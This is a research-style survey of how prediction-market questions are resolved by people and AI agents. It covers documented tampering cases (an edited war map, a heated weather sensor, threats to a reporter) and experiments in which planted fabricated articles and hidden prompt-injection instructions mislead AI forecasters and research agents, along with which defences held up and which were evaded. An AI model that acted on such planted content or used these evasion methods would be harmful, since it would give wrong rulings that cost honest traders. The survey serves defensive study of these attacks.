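Creators also have money at stake, because they keep a position in their own markets and earn 1.5% of the trading volume once a market settles. Gensyn nevertheless claims in its launch announcement, carried by AAP as *Gensyn Launches Delphi, the AI-Powered Information Market*, that settlement by AI removes "the risk of human manipulation or bias". That claim is too strong when a person with a financial interest supplies the evidence. Traders can compare the pasted data with the original source, but this check depends on someone making the effort.

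Gensyn does not appear to have published an error rate for Delphi, so Delphi's accuracy can't be compared with that of human resolvers or with the results of tests on old questions.

### Objection AI

Objection AI used AI to judge claims in the media rather than to resolve markets. Aron D'Souza, a lawyer who helped the investor Peter Thiel in his legal campaign against Gawker Media, launched it in spring 2026 with Thiel among its backers. D'Souza called it a "private AI tribunal" where people could dispute published statements (Parmar, 2026, *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism*). Critics worried about its effect on press freedom.

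One claim on the site was that the podcaster Joe Rogan had promoted ivermectin, described as "horse dewormer", as a cure for Covid-19. Another was Senator Bernie Sanders's statement that Benjamin Netanyahu is a war criminal. A forecasting question about whether Netanyahu is a war criminal would have to specify what counts, such as a conviction by a named court before a certain date. Sanders's statement has no such criteria, so an AI judge would first have to choose a definition, and that choice could determine the verdict. Unlike traders, who can read a market's rules and decline to bet, a journalist whose article someone disputes has not chosen to take part.

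The site went offline in late May, shortly after D'Souza spoke to The Intercept. In a notice on the site, the company said it was rebuilding "due to feedback" and referred to a "primary sourced future". D'Souza told Parmar that customers had asked for more complex investigations and were willing to pay much more for them. Neither explanation shows whether the verdicts were accurate, and Objection AI does not appear to have published any test of them.

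## Cases in which people tampered with the evidence

Even a resolver that reasons perfectly will give a wrong answer if someone has altered its evidence. Four Polymarket questions from 2025 and 2026 drew attention because people apparently interfered with a source, threatened a reporter, or used a large share of the votes to sway the ruling. The main events are fairly well documented, but there is little documentation of who was responsible or why.

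### An edited map of the war in Ukraine

In November 2025, traders could bet on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month. The outcome of the market depended on a specific intersection, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* (2025). The market's source of record was an interactive map from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* says traders staked a total of $1.3 million. Some stood to make a 33,000% profit, so they must have paid about 0.3 cents for each contract that would pay $1.

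Shortly before the market resolved, the map changed to show Russia controlling the intersection, although there was no other sign of an advance. People who had bet on Yes were paid, and the advance then disappeared from the map, as 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* first reported.

The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms that someone made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" but doesn't mention betting or name anyone. The next day, ISW removed a researcher's name from its map credits, and an unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired the person. None of this proves that the researcher made the edit or profited from it.

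The published times of the edit also conflict. ISW dates it to the night of 15–16 November in Washington, but 404 Media reports that the map showed the capture just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, which was 5:48 a.m. in Washington. Unless there were two edits, one of these times is wrong.

Some traders also suspect that an earlier edit was improper. On 29 October, just before another market resolved, ISW's map showed a railway in Kupiansk as taken by Russia, while two rival maps did not. This difference is much weaker evidence of tampering, since maps of a moving front often differ for honest reasons.

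### A warm evening at a Paris airport

Polymarket used to settle its daily questions about the highest temperature in Paris with readings from one weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026, the readings jumped by 4°C and 5°C, each time to the highest of the day. On the second evening, the reading had fallen from 18.8°C to 16.9°C before it rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Traders had bet about $1.4 million on the two days combined, more than twice the usual amount for each.

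One trader staked $119 on the second day and made a profit of $21,398, as NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reported. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that the bet was 20 times the trader's usual size and that no other station in the area had recorded the spike. A trader also made almost €30,000 on the first day, according to Mealha (2026), in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?*

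Traders and independent meteorologists noticed the readings and discussed them on a French weather forum. Ruben Hallali, whose company certifies weather insurance at the airport and so watches the station closely, was among those who alerted the French weather service, Météo-France. Météo-France's technicians inspected the station, and the service filed a police complaint based on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of the data, it told DL News.

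The evidence for tampering is strong, but nobody appears to have proved it in court. Paris prosecutors opened an investigation on 4 May, and in July the French gambling regulator, ANJ, still wrote only that sensors "may have been hacked" (*Promotion of illegal gambling services*, 2026). The popular story that someone used a hair dryer began as speculation among traders and weather watchers.

Polymarket switched to a station at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, on 19 April. It left the earlier results in place and gave no refunds, according to Mealha.

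### Threats over a missile report

On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh. Traders had wagered more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. CTech's *I knew I had reported accurately and would not change it* later put the total at $23 million. Missiles that Israel intercepted did not count, even if the debris caused damage, so the outcome of the bet depended on whether a warhead or only fragments had landed. The rules that Fabian quotes do not name a source of record, but some traders treated his report as decisive.

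In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (2026), Fabian describes what followed. Strangers emailed to ask him to change "missile" to "fragments". Someone then circulated a forged screenshot in which he appeared to agree. A trader offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to make the change. Finally, a man calling himself Haim sent messages that mentioned Fabian's family and said Fabian was about to cost a group of bettors $900,000. The Washington Post reports in *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026) that it reviewed one of the threatening messages.

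Fabian left the report unchanged and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved. Fabian does not say in his article how the market settled. The attempt to change the evidence is well documented, but it failed, though the forged screenshot may have influenced people who saw it.

### The vote on a minerals deal

In the fourth case, UMA's token holders accepted Yes as the answer, and no source was altered. The $7 million market, open in March 2025, was on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. The price of Yes rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although the two governments had not announced an agreement, according to a CoinDesk report carried by Cryptonewz (2025).

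Some people suspected a voter called BornTooLate.eth, who held about 1.3 million tokens, one of the five largest stakes (Cryptonewz). Cointelegraph quoted a researcher who posts as Vladimir S. as saying that one holder had cast 5 million tokens through three accounts, a quarter of all the votes. If so, the whole vote was about 20 million tokens, and BornTooLate.eth's holding was only about 6.5% of it.

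A quarter of the votes is not a majority, so many other voters must also have chosen Yes. Some may have honestly believed that a deal was practically certain. Others may have followed the large holder to avoid UMA's fine for losing voters. Votes are hidden, but the online debate beforehand can reveal which way a large holder is leaning.

UMA's supporters denied that there had been an attack. The motive is also unclear. Vladimir S. said the holder had profited, but CoinDesk's report, reposted as *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*, found no sign of a large payday. Polymarket conceded that the market had resolved too soon, but said this was not a "market failure" and refused refunds (Cryptonewz). The market clearly paid out on a deal that didn't exist, but whether anyone rigged the vote is not well established.

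### Why a named source becomes a target

Naming one source makes a question easier to settle, but people with money on the question then know what to change. The map and weather markets both had this weakness, and a resolver that followed the rules faithfully would not have helped. A person or a language model checking ISW's map while it was altered would have ruled Yes.

Several of Polymarket's Ukraine contracts name backups to use if ISW's map is unavailable. The first is a Ukrainian map called DeepState, and the second is a "consensus of credible reporting", according to CryptoSlate's *How Polymarket war betting is putting civilians at risk*. These rules would not bring in a backup if ISW's map were false but still available.

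The Paris case is odder because the ruling may have been correct. If a question asks for the highest temperature a particular station recorded, the answer for 15 April was 21.9°C, even if someone had heated the sensor. The fault is then in the question, which was about the station's reading when traders presumably thought they were betting on the actual temperature.

Checking an answer against the market price, as UMA's experimental bot does, would probably not help either. Traders try to predict how a market will resolve, so once the map or the thermometer shows a false result, the price tends to move toward that result.

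Tampering can pay even in a small market, because contracts on unlikely outcomes are so cheap. The Paris trader's $119 bought contracts that paid out about $21,517. Suppose that someone planning to tamper with a sensor had a 50% chance of success with the same bet. The expected gain, before the cost of tampering, would be:

0.5 × $21,517 − $119 ≈ $10,640

The scheme would be worth trying if that amount outweighed the equipment, the effort and the risk of punishment. A platform can make tampering riskier by punishing offenders, and Polymarket's guidelines already prohibit some trades by people who could affect the outcome (Fortune (2026)). But the Paris trader deleted the account, and ANJ complained that Polymarket had no system for checking the identities of its French and European users.

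The organisations that produce the evidence have little reason to protect it from gamblers. Météo-France's station exists to help aircraft land safely. ISW told 404 Media that it "strenuously objects" to the use of its maps to settle bets. Meduza (2025) reported that by mid-November 2025, Polymarket had nearly 100 active markets on the war, with almost $100 million at stake.

### Remedies and their costs

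No single safeguard would have dealt with all four cases. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each would have helped.

| Remedy | Edited map | Weather sensor | Threatened journalist | Minerals vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several independent sources | Probably | Yes | Partly | No |
| One-day delay before settlement | Yes | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| Saved copy of the first version | No | No | Yes | No |
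| Discretion to reject a source | Yes, if someone noticed in time | Yes, if someone noticed in time | Not needed | No |

If the Paris market had used the median reading from three stations, heating one sensor would have had little effect on the result. Assuming each attempt at tampering worked half the time, the attacker would have had to target all three sensors to keep a 50% chance of success. Their break-even spending per sensor would have fallen from about $10,640 to about $3,550.

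Using several sources can make a question ambiguous. Weather stations often disagree by a degree even when no one has tampered with them, as they do in New York, so the question writer must specify in advance how to combine their readings. For the war maps, a rule that required two sources to agree might leave a question about a real advance unresolved for days. Sources that look separate may also depend on one another. One person who emailed Fabian complained that an Indian news site was already repeating his report, so a resolver that counted both articles would have been relying on Fabian's report alone.

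Waiting a day before settling the contract would have exposed ISW's false edit, which was gone by the next morning. ISW now marks its map while staff are editing and again when the day's changes are final. A contract could accept only the final version, and traders would wait less than a day longer.

Other problems take longer to find. Polymarket changed its Paris weather station 13 days after the first spike, so a short delay in settlement might not have helped. A long delay ties up traders' money and gives up the speed that makes automatic settlement attractive. Waiting can also make pressure on a source worse. The messages to Fabian went on for about six days, and a later deadline would have given the senders more time.

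A market could commit to using a news report as first published and save a copy, so that nobody would gain by threatening the reporter into changing it. But this rule would have preserved the false edit to ISW's map, and it would also keep honest mistakes that a newspaper later corrects. A better rule would be to save copies at several times and send the question to a person if the copies differ. That works well for a map that changes briefly, but it doesn't help when a thermometer's false reading stays in the record.

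Someone with the discretion to reject a corrupted source could have refused to use the map or the Paris readings. Metaculus and Kalshi already have some power to replace a source, but traders must trust whoever has that power. A trader who bet on the station's reading in good faith could fairly object to losing because an official decided the reading was suspicious.

In the minerals vote, UMA's voters accepted an answer that had no evidence behind it, though they could have rejected it. Giving people more freedom to depart from a source helps only if they are less corruptible than the source. An AI resolver with no money on the outcome would still have to work out which source to distrust. Andrew Hall argues in an essay for a16z crypto that AI judges are harder to manipulate when they draw on diverse sources.

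For most questions, the most practical approach is probably to combine a main source, an independent second source and a short delay, and to have a person decide only when the sources conflict. This would add little work for ordinary markets, where the sources nearly always agree. The delay should be longer for markets with a lot of money on an unlikely outcome.

### Tampering that nobody notices

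These four cases are known because they were conspicuous. A thermometer reading rose by five degrees on a cooling evening, and an entire Russian advance disappeared overnight. Someone who warmed a sensor slightly at the hottest time of day might change the answer without being noticed. Nobody knows how many such cases there are, so the four incidents can't be used to estimate how often tampering happens. The remedies that would have worked on them may also work less well on subtler attempts.

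These cases are also poor evidence about AI resolvers, because people appear to have made most or all of the rulings. An AI agent could have compared the airport's readings with those of nearby stations in seconds, which few people would bother to do for a small market. But an agent told to read the criteria extremely literally, as Bosse and colleagues' agents were, would have had no reason to check a second station. Experiments in which researchers plant falsehoods themselves are a better way to measure how readily models believe them.

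## Experiments with false and hostile web pages

No published experiment appears to have planted false sources and measured how an AI resolver ruled. The closest tests use language models that search for evidence and then forecast events, answer questions or write research reports. Like a resolver, these models must reach a conclusion from web pages that strangers wrote.

Someone who wants a model to reach a wrong conclusion can publish a false report that reads like ordinary news, and can write or place it so that a search is likely to return it. They can also put instructions on a page telling the model what to conclude, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. The difference matters for defence because comparing sources may expose a false report but does not stop a model from following instructions.

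### The effect of one false article

*One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.20, on 308 resolved questions about sports, politics and the economy, most of them from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. The models forecast each question from five news passages. When the top passage was a fabricated article, 74% of the forecasts that had favoured the opposite outcome switched to the one the article supported. The rate was 88% for politics and 51% for sports, and it barely differed between models. Across all forecasts, the fabricated article changed the favoured outcome 52% of the time, compared with 17% for a genuine article in the same position.

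Changing a forecast in this test may have been reasonable, because a good forecaster should react to important news and these models couldn't check whether the news was real.

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) let models check a false article against true ones. Shah and Ozgur built four fictional webs with 15,476 articles in total and wrote 587 questions about them, with several independent articles supporting each true answer. They then put one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and that of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fell from 48.4% to 16.7%. The models had no limit on searching or reading, but GPT-5 used its tools about as often with the false article (6.6 times per question) as without it (6.5 times).

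People using the same search tool on 50 of the questions scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. Both the people and the models were told to be sceptical of sources. The people answered each question under both conditions, so their first attempt may have helped with the second. Even so, the gap between the people and the models is very large, and suggests that the questions could be answered with ordinary care. Newer models might do much better than GPT-5.

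In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that research a topic over many steps and then write a report. They ran two open-source agents, each with three different models, on 100 research tasks, and chose a false conclusion for each task. Without false documents, no report endorsed the false conclusion, but with one false document among the search results, an average of 54.7% did.

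Zhu and colleagues had five models, including these three, check the documents beforehand, and kept only the documents that all five identified as misleading. A model can therefore recognise a false document when checking it is the only task, yet adopt its conclusion during a longer task. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 85.5% of reports when the document arrived just before the final writing stage, about twice the rate for documents that arrived earlier.

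### Number, authority and agreement

Increasing the number of false articles had a stronger effect on some systems than on others. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested small open models on 500 resolved questions, using an archive of 17.4 million news articles. The table compares their results with those of Zhu and colleagues.

| False documents | Small forecaster: forecasts that crossed 50% to Yes | Open-source research agents: reports with the false conclusion | Gemini Deep Research: reports with the false conclusion |
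|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 54.7% | 27% |
| 3 | 70% | 61.0% | 54% |
| 5 | 74% | 58.3% | 50% to 56% |

False content accounts for about 44 percentage points of the forecaster's 74%, because five balanced articles on the same topics moved 30% of the forecasts to Yes. For the open-source research agents, one document caused nearly all the harm.

Findings differ on whether a source's apparent authority matters. Zhu and colleagues found that the open-source agents adopted the false conclusion in 61% of reports when the document seemed to come from a prestigious institution and 46% when it seemed to come from an obscure one. For Gemini Deep Research, the figures were 54% and 8%. Lu and Zhang found no difference between articles attributed to major news agencies and the same articles attributed to unknown websites. Their system reduced each article to bullet points before forecasting, which may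 have removed the publisher's name.

In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) told four models, without giving evidence, that either an expert or a majority had chosen a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. When a model had first answered correctly, it switched to the wrong answer 41.1% of the time if told that an expert had chosen it and 12.5% of the time if told that a majority had.

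In a test on 41 questions about share prices, Zhang and Stadie gave models two fabricated articles that pointed in opposite directions. The models' explanations mentioned the conflict 83% of the time, but none of the 614 expressed doubt about which way the price would move. A resolver that behaved like this would describe the conflict in its evidence but still issue a ruling.

### Getting a false page into the search results

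A false page can do harm only if the resolver reads it. On the 308 questions, a forecaster that searched once found the fabricated article in 23% to 33% of runs, depending on the subject. Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from their published descriptions, one by the investment firm Bridgewater's AIA Labs and one by xAI. Both run many searches and found the article in 83% to 98% of runs. Thorough searching helps a resolver find evidence of real events, but it also raises the chance of finding a false page.

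The larger systems also read more genuine news, which weakened the false article's effect but did not eliminate it. On political questions, the article reversed 63% and 74% of the opposing forecasts in the two systems, compared with 31% for the forecaster that searched once.

These archives held only about 4,000 passages each, so a false page might be much harder to find on the open web. But Lu and Zhang's system retrieved 84% of the planted articles from an archive of 17.4 million. It matched articles to questions by meaning alone, whereas a commercial search engine may also consider a site's reputation.

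A false page may influence an AI system even when it doesn't rank first. Zhu and colleagues found almost the same adoption rate whether false documents were at the front of the search results (66.2%) or the back (64.5%). Lu and Zhang found that forecasts moved 26 points when a false article ranked first and only 8 when the highest-ranked one was seventh or lower. But they did not set the ranks, and higher-ranked articles also matched the question more closely, which may explain some of the difference.

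### Instructions addressed to the model

None of these studies tested pages that contain instructions to the model. The clearest examples of such instructions come from scientific publishing, where some authors hid instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) gives a 98.6% success rate for hidden instructions across different models. But in its author's own tests, they did not change the output when the user had explicitly asked for criticism.

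Neither result is much help in estimating how often a hidden instruction would change a ruling. The second suggests that a resolver's prompt could offer some protection. For example, Bosse and colleagues told their agents to look for a subtle mistake in their own reasoning. That instruction might also make the agents less likely to follow a suggestion on a page, though nobody appears to have tested this.

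The usual defence is to separate page text from instructions, for example by marking all retrieved web text as evidence that the model must not obey. Microsoft and NVIDIA also offer filters that scan retrieved documents. No published test appears to measure how well either method protects a resolver, and neither would stop a false news report that contains no instructions.

Allen and colleagues argue that defences inside the model won't be enough as AI agents gain autonomy, and that the surrounding system has to provide protection. For many agents, this can mean limiting what they can do, such as blocking them from sending emails. Such limits help less with a resolver, because the attacker only wants it to give the wrong answer.

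### Chatbots and real falsehoods

Audits of chatbots are more encouraging, at least for well-known falsehoods. In August 2026 NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions based on false claims spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives one example, a question about why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than the search engines, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse.

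The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported less reassuring results in the same month. Several models repeated false claims about wars and fake images, both before and after Full Fact published articles correcting them.

The difference in claims may explain much of the contrast. A chatbot can find many corrections to a false story about the shelling of a famous monastery. There may be none for a false story about a minor company's product launch, and a resolver might have to rule within hours of the story's publication.

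Errors in the question itself can also mislead a model. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) inserted a false detail, such as the wrong person or date, into questions about real news. Grok 4 still answered 70% correctly, but GPT-5 answered only 19% correctly, close to the 17% expected from guessing among six options. A mistake in a question's background section could mislead a resolver in the same way.

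### Why resolution is especially exposed

A market's question and deadline are public, so an attacker knows what a false report should say and when to publish it. The reward can also be large. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that contracts on the losing side become almost worthless once the outcome is clear, but pay in full if someone reverses the ruling.

Someone attacking a forecaster has to guess the outcome. On Zhang and Stadie's share-price questions, the fabricated articles supported the correct answer about half the time, so the models' average accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy fell from 50% to 15% on questions where the articles supported the wrong answer and rose from 46% to 86% where they supported the correct one. Someone attacking a resolver usually knows what happened and pushes for the opposite answer, so a successful attack produces a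 wrong ruling.

In the forecasting experiments, the imagined attacker had no access to the target system or feedback from it. If the model were fixed in advance, as Andrew Hall proposes in his essay for a16z crypto, an attacker would have both access and feedback, so false reports might succeed more often than in these tests. A model that changes without notice is harder for an attacker to study, but honest traders can't predict its rulings either.

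Resolvers probably share the basic weakness, since they also rule on recent events that the model did not learn about in training. The rates are much less likely to apply to them. After a major event, hundreds of true reports would contradict a false one, which should make a resolver safer than a forecaster. But a false report aimed at a resolver could state the outcome outright, which Zhang and Stadie did not allow in their fabricated articles. An obscure question, such as whether anyone had invited bids for part of an undersea cable, might also have no true reports to contradict the false one.

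A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could take resolved questions, save the genuine coverage in a private archive, and have AI systems and people resolve each question with and without false reports added. The questions should cover both famous and obscure events, because the number of true reports probably matters most.

### How well the defences worked

All the defences in the table reduced the effect of false articles. The success rate is the share of opposing forecasts that changed sides, except for Zhu and colleagues, where it is the share of reports that adopted the false conclusion.

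| Defence | Source | Attack success without and with the defence | What weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only approved publishers | Lu and Zhang | 74% → 14% | Forged publisher names (77%) |
| Forecast from each article separately and take the median | Lu and Zhang | 56% → 18% | Five false articles instead of one (52%) |
| Have a model remove articles it thinks are fabricated | Zhang and Stadie | 74% → 23% | Real articles with one altered fact (32%) |
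| Have separate runs search separate parts of the archive | Zhang and Stadie | 82% → 14% | Four false articles instead of one (38%) |
| Tell the agent to verify important claims | Zhu and colleagues | 60–76% → 37–57% | Results varied by model |
| Have a second agent check the finished report | Zhu and colleagues | 60–76% → 20–58% | The checker could find the same false document |

Roughly 10% to 20% of forecasts change sides between runs even without an attack, so the first four defences stopped nearly all of the simplest attack's effect. An approved list looks best in theory, but it works only if the system can verify where an article came from. It could also exclude a local website that has the only report of a minor event.

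Removing suspicious articles has a more serious drawback, because it also removes genuine ones. Without a web search, the models that Zhang and Stadie tested labelled 98% of fabricated passages as fabricated, but also 46% of genuine ones. The filter built on these labels discarded 47% of genuine new articles, which are what a resolver needs. Checking each claim with a separate search might work better, but that search would also rely on the web that the attacker is trying to corrupt.

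The filter combined with separate searches withstood four false articles, but sixteen altered copies of a real article raised the reversal rate to 18%, compared with 9% for a repeat run without an attack. The combination required 48 model calls per forecast. It also required control over the whole archive, so a resolver that searches the open web could not use it.

None of these studies measured the effect of archived copies, which might have exposed the brief edit to the war map.

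Adding sources doesn't guarantee much protection either, because models don't weigh them equally. *Manipulation-Resistant Prediction Market Derivatives with Language Models* offers a proof that corrupting one of n equally weighted sources can move a model's probability by at most 1/n. But in the rebuilt AIA system, where the fabricated article was one of about 22 passages that each agent read, the agents gave the invented event as the reason for 77% of their forecasts.

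Using several models can make errors more likely if they all read the same page, as Kota's three models did. Suppose each model has a 74% chance of following a false article. Even if their errors were unrelated, a majority would follow it 83% of the time, because voting helps only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. All three would agree on the false answer 41% of the time, and a rule that refers only disagreements to people would miss those cases. If the models searched separately and each had only a 28% chance of finding the article, and then a 74% chance of following it, a majority would follow it about 11% of the time.

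A more promising rule would require a second independent source before an automatic ruling. The AIA system has a supervising model that reviews the agents' forecasts, and in 29% of the attacked runs it flagged that the event appeared in only one report or was missing from other coverage. But its forecast replaced theirs in only 10 of 300 runs, because the system allowed this only when the supervisor's confidence was high. A resolver could instead send every single-source ruling to a person, though many of these rulings would be based on true reports of obscure events.

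*The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026) distinguishes between search agents that adopt a false claim and those that notice a conflict but can no longer answer. A resolver that refers every conflict to a person is safer than one that guesses, but an attacker could then delay a payout by publishing a contradictory page.

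## What wrong resolutions do to benchmarks and trained forecasters

A wrong resolution takes money from prediction market traders who were right. It also worsens the benchmark scores of forecasters who were right, and rewards a model in training for a bad forecast. The amount of harm depends on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern.

### Random errors punish justified confidence

Suppose a resolver flips each outcome with probability e, recording a Yes as No or a No as Yes. An event with true probability q then goes on record as Yes with probability:

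r = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = q(1 − 2e) + e

A forecaster who gives the event probability p has an expected Brier score of:

r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p² = (p − r)² + r(1 − r)

The last term is the same for every forecaster, so the forecast with the best expected score is r, not the true probability q. With a 5% error rate, r is 59% for an event with a 60% chance, which hardly matters. For an event that is certain to happen, r is 95%, and a forecaster who says 99% loses most of their advantage over one who says 90%.

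| Error rate | Score for a 99% forecast | Score for a 90% forecast | Advantage of the 99% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0001 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 |
| 5% | 0.0491 | 0.0500 | 0.0009 |
| 6% | 0.0589 | 0.0580 | −0.0009 |

The two forecasters' ranking reverses at an error rate of 5.5%. Errors also limit how well anyone can score. Someone who knew every outcome and always forecast 0% or 100% would score e instead of zero, so resolution errors matter more as forecasters improve.

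Weather forecasters have a similar problem, because they check forecasts against imperfect instruments. Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, build on earlier work showing that such errors can make the wrong forecast look best. For Yes/No questions, Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give a correction. With equal error rates for Yes and No, it is:

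corrected score = [(1 − e) × score against the recorded outcome − e × score against the opposite outcome] / (1 − 2e)

Individual corrected scores can be negative, but on average they equal the scores that perfect resolution would have given. The correction adds random variation, so a benchmark needs more questions. A fuller version allows different error rates for Yes and No, but it requires knowing both rates, and the formula assumes that errors are unrelated to the forecasts.

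### Does Gemini 3 Pro's lead survive?

Bosse and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a Brier score of 0.134 and GPT-5 a score of 0.149, using a resolver with an estimated error rate of 4.9%. Averaged over many questions, random errors change a forecaster's score as follows:

recorded score = (1 − 2e) × true score + e × (1 − 2h)

Here h is the average of p(1 − p), which measures how cautious a forecaster is. It is 0 for someone who always says 0% or 100% and 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. If the two models were equally cautious, random errors shrank the gap between them from about 0.017 to 0.015. Random errors could have put the wrong model ahead only if Gemini 3 Pro's h was about 0.15 higher than GPT-5's, which is very unlikely because h can't exceed 0.25.

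The 4.9% error rate is uncertain, partly because it treats one expert's rulings as correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for the resulting bias. If the expert wrongly rejected 2% of the resolver's correct rulings and wrongly accepted 2% of its mistakes, the resolver's true error rate was about 3%. If the expert, who used AI assistance, instead rejected 1% of the correct rulings and accepted half of the mistakes, it was about 8%.

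Bosse and colleagues also tested the ranking by resampling. They drew 10,000 random samples of questions from their set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the scores for each sample. Gemini 3 Pro came first in every sample and GPT-5 came second in 99.1% of them. This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on a few lucky questions, although the method treats related questions as independent.

Resampling can't detect systematic errors, because every new sample reuses the same recorded outcomes. If the resolver's mistakes favour one model, they favour it in nearly every sample. Adding questions would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong score.

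Gemini 3 Pro's first place is probably correct, because nearly every wrong Yes or No would have had to favour it to account for its lead. One flipped outcome changes the difference between two forecasters' scores on that question by twice the gap between their forecasts, or 0.6 if they differ by 30 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro's total lead over about 1,494 questions was roughly 22 points, so at that gap, about 37 wrong rulings in its favour would account for the lead. The estimated error rate implies about 73 errors in the whole set, but half of the errors in the expert's sample were missed annulments, which suggests only about 37 wrong Yes or No rulings. GPT-5's lead of 0.006 per question over GPT-5 Mini is less secure, since about 15 wrong rulings in GPT-5's favour would account for it.

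### A resolver that leans towards No

A resolver that answers No when it finds nothing will miss some events that happened. Suppose that half of a set of events happen and the resolver misses one in five of those, so it records 40% of the set as Yes. A forecaster who correctly says 50% for each event gets a Brier score of 0.25, which is worse than the 0.24 for a forecaster who says 40%. With perfect resolution, the forecaster who says 40% would have scored 0.26.

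Wrongly resolving questions as No could also make good forecasters look too optimistic. The models that Bosse and colleagues tested gave average forecasts of 37% to 42%, but only 29% of the questions resolved Yes. If even the lowest of those averages was right, the resolver wrongly recorded about 8% of all questions as No. The expert found only one such error in a sample of 100 questions. At an error rate of 8%, a sample of that size would contain one or none less than once in 400 tries. Most of the models' optimism was therefore probably real, unless the expert missed the same events as the resolver.

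### A resolver related to the forecaster

Gemini 3 Pro ranked first, and three Gemini 3 Pro agents made most of the rulings behind that ranking. A model could gain from this without deliberate favouritism. One question was whether Russia or China would "explicitly declare" that it was not implementing the UN sanctions reimposed on Iran. A model that reads "explicitly declare" loosely would give Yes a high probability in October and might accept a vague statement as a Yes in January. A forecaster with a stricter, better reading would then lose points.

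GPT-5 beat both older Gemini models, so the resolver did not simply favour all Google models. But an older Gemini model may not share Gemini 3 Pro's readings, and Bosse and colleagues do not report rankings under a different resolver.

The most useful check would be to have people, and a resolver from another company, rule again on the questions where two leading forecasters differ most, since those questions largely decide the ranking. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a study of training data labelled by a language model, notes that a second screening pass can't remove errors it shares with the model that wrote the labels, so the study also compares the labels with those of a model from another family. This comparison is still weaker than a human check, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

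Confident forecasts that appear to have failed are another good place to look for wrong resolutions. If events given a 99% chance happen 99% of the time and the resolver has a 5% random error rate, about five in six of the apparent failures are the resolver's mistakes. But researchers should also check a sample of the apparent successes, because correcting only the failures would improve every confident forecaster's score, deserved or not.

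A third check is to compare the ranking with one based on questions that no language model resolved. The benchmark by Karger and colleagues has many such questions. Its dataset questions are better for this than its market questions, because it scores unresolved market questions against the crowd's latest forecast. A different ranking wouldn't prove that the resolver was biased, because predicting a data series may take different skills from predicting a diplomatic decision.

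### Training on automatic resolutions

Several groups have used AI-generated questions to train forecasters with reinforcement learning. The model makes several forecasts for each question, and training shifts it towards those that score best against the recorded outcome. The table covers tests on questions that a forecasting platform or prediction market had resolved.

| Study | Model trained | Training questions | Test | Score before and after |
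|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 | 10,000 from Polymarket and 100,000 AI-generated | 1,265 Polymarket questions | 0.215 → 0.190 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 AI-generated | 293 Metaculus questions | 0.247 → 0.179 |
| Thinking Machines | gpt-oss-120b | About 10,000 AI-generated | A 2025 Metaculus tournament | 38.6 → 45.8 (higher is better) |
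| *AlphaBet*, using the recipe from Chandak and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | AI-generated from news | 230 Polymarket events | 0.731 → 0.765 |

The last row uses a form of the Brier score for questions with several possible answers, so its numbers can't be compared with those in the other rows.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 0.199 after training on the Polymarket questions alone. The 0.190 came from adding the AI-generated questions and combining seven forecasts. In the later study by Turtel and colleagues, taking the median of seven forecasts from an untrained model improved its Metaculus score by 0.008. Combining forecasts could therefore explain nearly all of the 0.009 improvement here, and the 100,000 extra questions may have added little. Polymarket's own prices scored 0.151, much better than the trained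 model.

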